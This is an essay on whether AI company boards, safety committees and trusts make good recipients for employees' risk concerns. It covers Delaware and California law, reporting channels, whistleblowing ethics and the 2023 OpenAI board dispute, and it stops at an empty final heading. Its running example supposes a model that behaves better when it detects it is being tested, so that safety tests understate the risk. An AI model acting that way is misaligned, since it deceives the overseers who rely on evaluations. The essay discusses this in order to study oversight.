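# AI company boards, safety committees and trusts as recipients of employees' risk concerns

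## What the bodies are and how a concern reaches them

Some AI companies have set up bodies whose job is to put safety or a public mission above profit. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release of a model. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), who have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal forums and councils led mostly by senior executives.

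People who train and test AI models may notice a danger before anyone outside the company can. A concern is an employee's report that a company's model, conduct or decision creates a serious risk or breaks its safety policy. The recipient is the person or body that the employee addresses and that ought to act on the concern. People disagree about whether boards, safety committees and trusts make good recipients. The answer depends partly on company law and partly on how many people handle a concern before a director reads it.

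### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's board of directors picks and oversees the chief executive, who runs the organisation with other senior managers. Most outside directors have other jobs and meet only occasionally, so they know what management shows them and what they think to ask for.

In an ordinary company the directors answer to the stockholders. Anthropic's 2023 post introducing the Trust lists the reasons: stockholders elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Nobody else has the right to elect, remove or sue directors. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors may weigh the interests of employees or the public only so far as this also serves stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).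 A safety concern can still carry weight with such a board, since disasters are expensive, but only as a threat to the business.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit and has no stockholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI set conditions for the company's restructuring that October. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe their legal duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. The state attorney general supervises the charity on the public's behalf.

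The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between these two forms. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. But directors owe no duty to any individual because of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 for Anthropic's November listing, at which $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.

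Even a stockholder who can sue will find it hard to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a student lender, on this basis. The stockholders had attacked the directors' search for a better price, but had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. Cooley now advises PBC boards to keep minutes that show them weighing both of these interests alongside the stockholders' own. An employee's concern is probably worth more in writing in the board's papers than spoken, because it helps show what the directors knew when they decided.

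OpenAI Group PBC has a stricter rule for safety and security, where its directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' interests. Delaware's attorney general obtained this commitment (Delaware News, 2025), and California's memorandum also contains it.

### Committees, observers and purpose trusts

A board committee is a small group of directors assigned a subject, such as audit or pay, by the full board. It can examine the subject in more depth than the full board has time to, and its powers are whatever the board delegates. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. It had four members when O'Brien (2025) interviewed its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

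A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Kolter is an observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, which the SSC's chair is not allowed to join. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its own board and to the SSC, is also an observer there.

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold property for particular people who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Trust's aim is the same as the company's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds a special class of shares whose main use is to elect directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic expects the board, rather than the Trust, to make the important decisions,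 so a trustee who hears of a danger has to work through the directors.

### The path of a concern

Suppose a researcher thinks that a model due for release next week behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. If the researcher is right, the company's safety tests understate the risk.

A researcher with a concern will usually tell a colleague or a manager. The manager can explain the worry away, include it in a longer team report or ask for another experiment. Any of these can be done in good faith, since many early worries turn out to be mistaken or easy to fix, and a board that received every one would soon stop reading them. But the release date may pass before another experiment produces results.

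A researcher who wants to bypass their manager can turn to a safety officer or a hotline. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives reports that someone has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found that this channel covers only breaches of the RSP and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies. Whoever sorts the reports therefore has to decide which kind each one is. A researcher might report that the company fully followed its policy but that the policy tests for the wrong thing, which is hard to file as a breach. If the report is anonymous, the person reading it may also struggle to get technical questions answered.

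AIWI also found that a report about the RSO's own behaviour goes to Anthropic's president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board. This shortens the report's path to the board, and it also means that one person holds two of the positions along it.

The concern next reaches the executives, who decide on launches and prepare much of what the board reads. They probably have more power to reword it than anyone else on the path. "We cannot tell whether this model is safe" can become "testing found no evidence of unsafe behaviour, with some remaining uncertainty". Both sentences may be true, but a director would react to them differently. At Google DeepMind, this stage includes standing councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by two executives, reviews research and projects against the company's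 AI principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Google DeepMind (2025) also described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and recommends safety measures. It is less clear how a disputed concern moves on from there. The company's April 2026 safety framework mentions escalation procedures but doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI criticised this gap in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

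On a board committee, the chair's control of the agenda matters most. The chair can put a concern off to the next meeting, accept management's summary of it or ask to hear from the researcher in person. Under the memorandum with California, the SSC's chair receives everything that OpenAI Group PBC's board regularly receives, plus any further safety information that reaches that board. This lets the chair see what management sends to the board but does little to reveal what management leaves out. Another clause may help more, because it lets the Foundation call on the company's employees and resources where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can use this power well only if someone there knows whom to ask.

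The full board tends to get the committee's version of a concern, along with many other items, and the chief executive is often present as a director. An ordinary company has only its stockholders above the board, but OpenAI has the Foundation's board and Anthropic has the Trust. A concern may have passed through five or six people before it reaches either body.

An employee can also skip these steps and write to a director or trustee. That avoids the rewording, but the recipient will quite likely start by asking management whether the claim is true, which can reveal who made it.

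### Four tests for a recipient

The path suggests four things to check about any recipient: information, independence, authority and protection.

Information means that the body learns what matters, in time and in a form close to the original. Directors with no ties to management can still be uninformed if they spend a year reading only management's slides. Their independence would not make a release they approved any safer.

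Independence means that the body is free of the people it oversees. A council of executives may know a model well because its members built it, but they would be judging their own launch. Legal definitions of independence can be looser than this. Under Delaware's PBC law, a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director whose shares would gain value from a launch can count as disinterested in the decision. Overlapping membership can also weaken independence. Bret Taylor chairs both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation is supposed to control. California's memorandum requires at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair to stay off the company's board, but allows a year to arrange this.

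A body has authority if its decisions hold. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked "who actually gets to say no?" when safety and commerce collide. An observer can be fully informed but have no vote. A body that can halt a release can respond to a concern about a model due out next week, but one that can only replace directors must find new directors who will act, and the model may be out by then. Only a real conflict can reveal whether a formal power survives pressure from executives, staff and investors.

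Protection means that an employee who raises a concern is safe from retaliation, which is any adverse treatment for having raised it. This matters both for fairness to the employee and for whether the body works. A researcher who expects to lose a job or a promotion may say nothing, or may soften the report until it no longer alarms anybody. The body then has nothing to act on, and the other tests hardly matter.

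### Why AI risk is a hard case

Boards have long received reports of wrongdoing such as accounting fraud, where the money has already moved, the law forbids what happened, and an auditor can check the books. A concern about an AI model is often about something that has not happened yet, is not illegal, or cannot be checked in the same way.

Employees often raise concerns about harm that has not happened yet. The researcher in the example above is predicting how a model will behave once people use it, and a recipient who waits for proof may get it only after the damage is done. A reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a board that ignored one was negligent or sensible.

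The conduct may also be legal. One reason Anthropic gave for creating the Trust was that the laws and norms that restrain other industries with large effects on outsiders "have yet to catch up with AI". California and other governments have legislated since, but a company can still take a large risk without breaking the law. An employee who objects may be able to cite only the company's policy or their own judgment.

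The evidence can also be hard to judge. Kolter told O'Brien that some of the SSC's topics have "no real analogues in traditional security", and gave the example of models that make malicious users much better at designing bioweapons. Even written thresholds can leave room for disagreement. One of the levels in Google DeepMind's framework concerns a model capable enough that serious damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". The review in Frontier Risk called the definition vague and said it was unclear which tests would show whether a model had reached that level. If two specialists disagree about such a question, a director has little basis for choosing between them. One member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan, is also the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kolter has the technical background, but he also has another job, running a university department.

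Outside advice could help directors interpret the evidence, but it is usually confidential and may include details of unreleased models or of weaknesses that an attacker could use. So directors tend to rely on the company's own staff, who are sometimes the people whose work the concern is about.

### The main bodies at three companies

Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic bodies below stand above the company's own board. The Google DeepMind bodies are internal, but Google's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that one of them, the AGI Futures Council, includes directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

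| Body | Who appoints or leads it | What it oversees | What it can formally do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Its sitting directors | OpenAI Group PBC | Appoint and remove the PBC's directors; veto changes to its mission | California Attorney General |
| OpenAI Group PBC board | The Foundation's board | The company's management | Direct the company, considering only the mission on safety matters | California Attorney General |
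| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Safety and security practices across OpenAI | Require safeguards; halt a release | California Attorney General |
| Anthropic board | The Trust elects four directors; a stockholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1 percent, elects three | The company's management | Direct the company, balancing the three PBC interests | Zinner |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its sitting trustees | The make-up of Anthropic's board | Elect and remove a majority of directors | Anthropic |
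| Google DeepMind Launch Review forum | Internal | Model launches | Approve releases | Google |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Two executives as co-chairs | Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations | Evaluate and advise | Google DeepMind |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommend safety measures | Google DeepMind |
| AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term risks and opportunities of AGI | Make recommendations to the board and management | Google |

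## The case for taking concerns to the company's own bodies

Defenders of these bodies think employees should bring concerns to them before telling anyone outside the company. Company policies also encourage staff to raise concerns internally. Anthropic, for example, offers employees an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most people would probably start inside the company anyway. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Tom Devine, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told Canadian parliamentarians that more than 90 percent of employees go to their boss first.

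The practical arguments concern speed, confidentiality, the harm false alarms can do and directors' legal duties. Writers on the ethics of whistleblowing add that employees owe their employer a chance to put things right.

### Stopping a release in time

Some harms from an AI model could begin soon after its release, and the company may not be able to undo them. The people who run or control the company can stop a release the same day they hear of a concern. Outsiders would take longer, because a journalist would have to check the story and a court or regulator would have to hear the company's side. So an employee who wants to prevent the harm has to convince someone inside the company.

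The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows the strength and limits of this argument. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to fly below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers at two NASA centres objected that this amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight, according to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*. The shuttle flew, and seven astronauts died. The managers were the right people to tell, because no newspaper could have checked the engineers' analysis overnight, but they rejected the warning. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Occidental Engineering Case Study* concludes that a more responsive management, or another procedure for airing safety concerns, might have prevented the disaster. Defenders of company bodies can fairly say that a safety committee with the power to halt a launch is such a procedure.

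By this argument, OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release itself, is a better recipient than Anthropic's Trust, which can only replace directors.

### Showing the evidence without spreading it

The evidence behind a concern may be dangerous to publish. It might include a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, or test results showing which parts of a weapons project the model helps with most. Outsiders can't judge the concern well without seeing this material, but each additional person who sees it adds to the risk of a leak. Directors and trustees can examine it in confidence and make an informed decision with less danger to the public. Confidential review also keeps trade secrets from competitors, some of whom might be less careful.

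The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust tried to give its trustees this kind of access. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describe an agreement that lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort far out of proportion to the benefit. The company also sends the trustees its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A trustee who hears that a test went badly can therefore ask for the results, which a journalist could get only through a leak. But trustees can't ask about a test they don't know exists, and an employee may be the only person who will tell them about it.

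*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) supports the same caution, arguing that people who leak classified information should choose recipients carefully and remove details that could hurt someone. An employee who reports to a company trustee has much less to remove.

### Correcting a mistaken alarm

It is better to check employees' concerns inside the company first, because many will turn out to be wrong. A colleague can settle a mistaken concern by running another experiment, perhaps with a few days' work. A mistaken public accusation does much more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a company may face outside inquiries and restrictions, and that staff who did nothing wrong may suffer too.

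The strongest argument for internal reporting at AI companies may be that it can work with weak evidence, since so many early worries are hunches. A researcher might suspect, from three odd transcripts, that a model behaves better when it detects a test. The transcripts would be a poor basis for a newspaper story but a good reason to ask for another experiment.

A company can dismiss a correct warning as easily as a mistaken one. If nobody outside the company knows about the concern, a manager who wrongly dismisses it may never have to explain why.

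### Directors with a legal reason to listen

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh more than profit, and OpenAI Group PBC's directors must disregard profit on safety matters. An employee's warning that a release could hurt outsiders therefore bears on these directors' legal duty, which gives them a reason to listen even if the release would be profitable.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman make the legal part of this argument in Anthropic's case, and add that the trustees must use their powers to see that the company pursues both profit and its mission. But they write about who should choose the directors and do not discuss reports from staff. A director can also weigh a warning properly and still approve a launch.

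The lawyers also report that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together. When they do, management has its own reasons to fix the problem, and the employee may not need the board. The board matters most when the two conflict, for example when a delay would cost the company a large contract. The lawyers describe the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

### Reporting inside as a condition of going public

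The business ethicist Richard De George set out an influential rule for engineers and other employees of large companies. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes its five parts:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors.
3. If the superiors did not act, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
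4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George holds that an employee may go public after meeting the first three conditions and is obliged to after meeting all five. Someone who has told only a manager does not yet meet the third. His reasoning would probably also apply to a trust or nonprofit above the board, since an employee who had not tried it would still have an internal channel left.

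The philosopher Sissela Bok also wanted employees to try internal channels first. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public. She saw whistleblowing as dissent that also accuses particular people and breaches loyalty to colleagues. Because of the harm it does, she thought employees should use it only as a last resort, after considering the alternatives and finding them inadequate.

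In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argues that the standard theory has so many exceptions that it fits the facts badly. One of his objections is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm. If he is right, De George's fifth condition is rarely met and hardly anyone would have a duty to go public. Defenders of internal reporting might find some support in this, because it suggests that going public often fails too.

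De George and Bok mainly asked what an employee owes to an employer and to colleagues. An employee could have a duty to take a concern to the board first even if the board was unlikely to act, so their conditions aren't evidence of whether boards respond well to warnings.

### Evidence from company hotlines

The best evidence on whether internal reporting works comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of reporting systems. They included the type of problem, how often managers opened the report, how long the review took and how it ended, but not what the employee had written.

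Stubben and Welch then tested whether companies with more reports went on to have more or fewer fines and lawsuits, using regressions that control for other differences between companies. More reports might mean that a company has more problems, or that its managers hear about problems early enough to fix them. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

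*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the two researchers' 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely companies vary.

| Period after the reports | Difference in pending lawsuits | Difference in total settlements |
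|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9 percent fewer | 8.9 percent less |
| Three years | 6.9 percent fewer | 20.4 percent less |

For a company that would otherwise pay $10 million in settlements over three years, the last figure comes to about $2 million. The researchers found no sign that heavier use went with more reports to regulators, so employees at these companies did not seem to be complaining more through every channel.

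These are correlations, and good management could explain part of them, since a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies that used their systems more also tended to be older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker corporate governance were less likely to be active users. The controls reduce the influence of such differences but can't remove it.

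A low number of reports can also mean that staff are afraid to report or don't know how. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, according to NAVEX Global (2018). The same article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. Welch argued in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that boards should demand data on internal reports. An AI company's board could do the same, and should probably worry if several months pass without anyone reporting a safety concern.

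The result applies much less clearly to forecasts of catastrophe. Of the reports in the study, 54.9 percent were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1 percent were about workplace safety. Managers are well practiced in handling such complaints. The average company in the sample received nearly 2,000 reports, whereas an AI company might get only a handful of serious warnings about a model, each of a new kind.

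The incentives also differ. A manager who deals with a harassment complaint early may prevent a lawsuit, and rarely has to threaten the company's main product to do it. Acting on a warning about a new model could mean delaying the company's main product, while much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of how well a company handles warnings about its models, because a company that legally takes a serious risk and is lucky for years would look the same as one that handled its warnings well.

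The reports in the study also went to management, so the results can't show whether a board or a trust would respond better. Two lessons probably apply to boards and trusts too: employees know things their managers don't, and a company can act on that information early if someone passes it on. That is a good reason to have an internal channel, but it does little to justify relying on that channel alone.

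### When the recipient is part of the problem

All four practical arguments depend on the assumption that the recipient is not the source of the danger. If the chief executive has promised investors a launch date and the board has approved it, an employee who objects is asking them to reverse their own decision. They can still see the evidence and stop the release, but they have a motive to find the evidence weak.

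Reporting to managers can make matters worse. *Strategy for public interest leaking* warns that once someone speaks out, managers can hide the evidence or their own part in the problem. The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, accepts that employees can have an ethical duty to report internally first, but argues that the duty disappears if the company has no adequate way to handle reports. It says that management at the drug company GSK, for example, ignored evidence of misconduct found by the company's own investigation. The firm has a professional interest in such cases, but an employee at any company gains little from an investigation if the people under suspicion decide what to do with its findings.

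Defenders can reply that their rule already allows for this. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later wording of De George's conditions, under which an employee need use only as many internal procedures as the danger to others and the employee's own safety make reasonable. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* has the employee go to the board only "if necessary – and possible". Delmas likewise excuses people from trying lawful channels that would be useless, and thinks they can judge this partly from what happened to others. Her example is Thomas Drake of the National Security Agency, who complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges just before trial, and he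 pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Delmas argues that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013, had good reason to expect no better.

These exceptions make the rule more reasonable but harder to apply. An employee has to guess whether a board will listen, often without knowing how it treated the last person who raised a concern.

The defenders' stronger reply is that the employee should go above whoever caused the problem. If a manager is at fault, the employee can go to the safety officer, and if the executives are, to the board. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation could hear a complaint about the board. This works if the higher body took no part in the decision and doesn't depend on the people who did. The Trust meets this condition only in part, since Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive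 before appointing new ones. At OpenAI, several people sit on both the company's board and the Foundation's, so an employee who goes from one to the other may not reach anyone new.

Defenders can also point out that an employee who reports internally first can still go outside later. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* recommends this order and adds that, if the organisation does nothing, it is not enough for employees to say they did their best. But a researcher who has a concern a week before a release may have time to try only one recipient. Devine, too, wanted employees to be safe when they report internally, and said they must have the right to go public if the institution has a conflict of interest.

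## The case that company bodies cannot be relied on

Sceptics think conflicts of interest are normal at the top of an AI company. The companies need huge sums of money and are racing each other, so almost everyone who could act on a concern stands to lose something by doing so. Sceptics needn't believe that directors or executives are dishonest. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called the company's safety work sincere. Coxon's complaint was that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

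This pressure could cause a board, committee or trust to fail through four mechanisms, and a body that withstands one can still fail because of another.

### Directors depend on executives for information

OpenAI's board said it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, according to Editor & Publisher.

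The directors who took over disagreed. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that after six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they called Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Sceptics would find this only mildly reassuring, because directors might write the same thing if management had withheld information from them. A board needs a source other than management to find out whether management is leaving anything out.

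A concerned employee can be that second source, so this mechanism is partly a reason to tell the board. It counts against relying on the board mainly when the report must go through executives first, or when directors send it straight back to executives to check.

### Investors and staff can punish a board that acts

A board that blocks a launch may lower the company's value, at least for a while, and investors can respond by withholding money the company needs. Employees often have an interest in a high valuation too, because AI companies pay them partly in equity, which they keep only if they stay until it vests. Coxon left two months before his equity vested and said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

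Staff can also resist a board's decision. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal, according to OODA Loop, and he returned within days. Money may not have been their only motive, as they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a badly explained decision. Whatever the motive, a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the researchers leave too.

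Competition gives directors another reason not to delay a release. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that it pushes every developer of the most capable models to underinvest in safety. A director who accepts that a model is risky might still vote to release it, reasoning that a less careful rival is about to release something similar.

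A company can also change the rules that an employee's concern relies on. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). An employee who thinks the company is failing to control those risks can no longer cite the pledge.

### Executives influence who sits on the board

Directors who resist management may not stay on the board for long. Bloomberg, as summarised by OODA Loop, reported that before his dismissal Altman tried to have Toner removed from OpenAI's board after she co-wrote a research paper that partly criticised the company's safety practices. The business school IMD noted that when he returned, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board".

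Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who fired Sam Altman, stayed on OpenAI's board after Altman returned. But anyone who joined the board afterwards knew that the other three had lost their seats.

Executives can also weaken a board by influencing who joins it. A chief executive who helps choose directors will tend to suggest people who already trust the company's leaders, and those directors may be slower to believe an employee who contradicts those leaders. Anthropic's right to be consulted on new trustees raises a similar worry about the Trust.

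### A formal channel can absorb a warning

Even a safety committee whose members are all sincere can delay a warning to outsiders. Suppose the committee thanks an employee for a report, opens a review and asks for confidentiality while it investigates. The employee feels they have done their part, and waits. No regulator or journalist hears about the problem, and the company releases the model. Without the committee, the employee might have gone outside the company a month earlier.

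Promises can also keep concerns inside a company, because staff who believe them have little reason to complain in public. Jan Leike jointly led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future AI systems under human control. He left in May 2024, saying it had become clear that management did not intend to give his team the promised resources, according to Fortune (2024).

An employee who wants a company's safety committee to listen to future concerns has a motive to stay quiet about a current one. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes a similar problem across the AI safety field. Douglas thinks the field relies too much on building trust with insiders at AI companies, rather than putting public pressure on them. The paper's examples include junior safety researchers holding back from criticising the companies, and Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder,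 making one of its largest grants to obtain a seat on OpenAI's board.

There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others, because nobody can observe what an employee would have done without the channel. Outside scrutiny has sometimes begun only after people spoke publicly. In August 2024, two members of Congress questioned OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers after former employees had complained that internal criticism was often stifled, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

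### Toner and McCauley on self-governance

Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, published their account in The Economist in May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but now concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted*, 2024). They pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, and called for effective government regulation.

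The word "reliably" limits their claim, which would hold even if a board stopped some bad launches and missed others. They leave open whether a better-designed body could be relied on, and what an employee should do with a concern until the regulation exists. They also warn that poorly designed laws could burden smaller companies, and that the leading companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors.

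Their evidence comes mainly from one company and from a dispute they lost, although few people saw it more closely. The dispute was also about supervision rather than a dangerous model. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). The new board made a similar point in disputing the essay, citing a review's finding that concerns about the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. The episode therefore shows what can happen when a board removes a popular chief executive, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a board asks for a two-week delay.

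Toner has since described cases closer to that situation, in which companies ignored safety concerns to release products sooner, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's new board agreed with its two critics that effective regulation is needed.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October he addressed the companies' researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that shareholders, profit and competition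 constrain the chief executives, but rejects the argument that each company must therefore win the race.

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and says he does not judge those who stay. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he invites readers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

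Bengio's argument is about where a safety-minded person's work does the most good, and it could be right even if boards handled every report well. A company might fix every flaw its staff reported and still move too fast. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a particular board would act on a particular concern, or what an employee who decides to stay should do with one. Bengio is also less hopeful about outside help than Toner and McCauley are, because he doesn't expect enough government regulation in time.

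In the letter, Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept the race as a fact and try only to make their own work as safe as possible. He recognises something similar in his own past, when motivated reasoning let him put off thinking about the dangers of his research. Employees in that state of mind may never file a report, however good the reporting channel is.

### A strong claim and a weak one

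Sceptics may mean that the present bodies don't work, or, more strongly, that no internal body can work under this much financial pressure. The weaker claim, if true, is enough reason for an employee to be wary of taking a concern to one of these bodies. The stronger claim matters more for policy, because if it is true, trying to improve them is pointless.

The strong claim is false if even one company body has blocked something valuable against the executives' wishes and its decision held after investors and staff objected. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. That shows a company can give up a release despite commercial pressure, but it would be a full counterexample only if a board or committee had imposed the decision on executives who wanted to go ahead.

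To refute the weak claim, outsiders would need a longer record showing how many serious concerns each body had received, how soon a director saw them, what the company changed and what happened to the people who reported them. Very little of this is public. Benton complains more broadly that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. The secrecy also hides successes, since a committee might talk management out of a bad launch in private. The lack of known successes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but employees can't put much trust in successes they never hear about.

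The evidence so far supports the weak claim much better than the strong one, and several critics stop short of the strong one. Two watchdog groups compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a long and mostly damning collection of concerns about the company's leadership, but still concluded that OpenAI could one day meet their standards if it made serious changes (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, hoping that outside checks would shift incentives enough for the companies to address the risks, which assumes that the financial pressure can change.

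### Who informs the body if they leave

The main reply to the sceptics is that when employees leave, a board loses the people most able to tell it what is going on. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that an equally talented engineer who doesn't care about existential risk will take the empty job. If that is right, a safety committee would lose the staff most likely to notice and report a danger, and its directors would depend even more on executives.

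In a related argument about whole companies, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) opposes "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that safety-minded companies should stop and their employees should quit, whatever competitors do. Alexander supports working for a global pause but wants a fallback in case that fails, in which the more careful companies use whatever lead they have to research alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before they release superintelligence. They would need good alignment teams for this, and resignations would weaken those teams.

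Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that quitting while raising the alarm plainly works, and that it is unclear whether a few more resignations would hurt the fallback. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, according to Antonin, and lawmakers called for regulation. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the fallback because he thinks it amounts to saying that "we are the good guys" and so should build dangerous AI first. Sceptics of company bodies similarly worry that a board that believes its company is the careful one has a ready excuse for approving the next model.

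A resignation can alarm millions of people without changing any of the company's safety tests. Halberstadt suggests that employees state their red lines publicly before they join, and resign if the company crosses them, preferably together with colleagues. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its directors by threatening to quit, but a threat to quit over an unsafe launch might help a board by giving directors a commercial reason to delay it.

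The reply is a weaker objection to bypassing a company body than to leaving the company, because an employee who takes a concern to an outside authority can still inform the board and, if the law protects them well enough, can stay in the job.

### Why Christiano joined OpenAI's board

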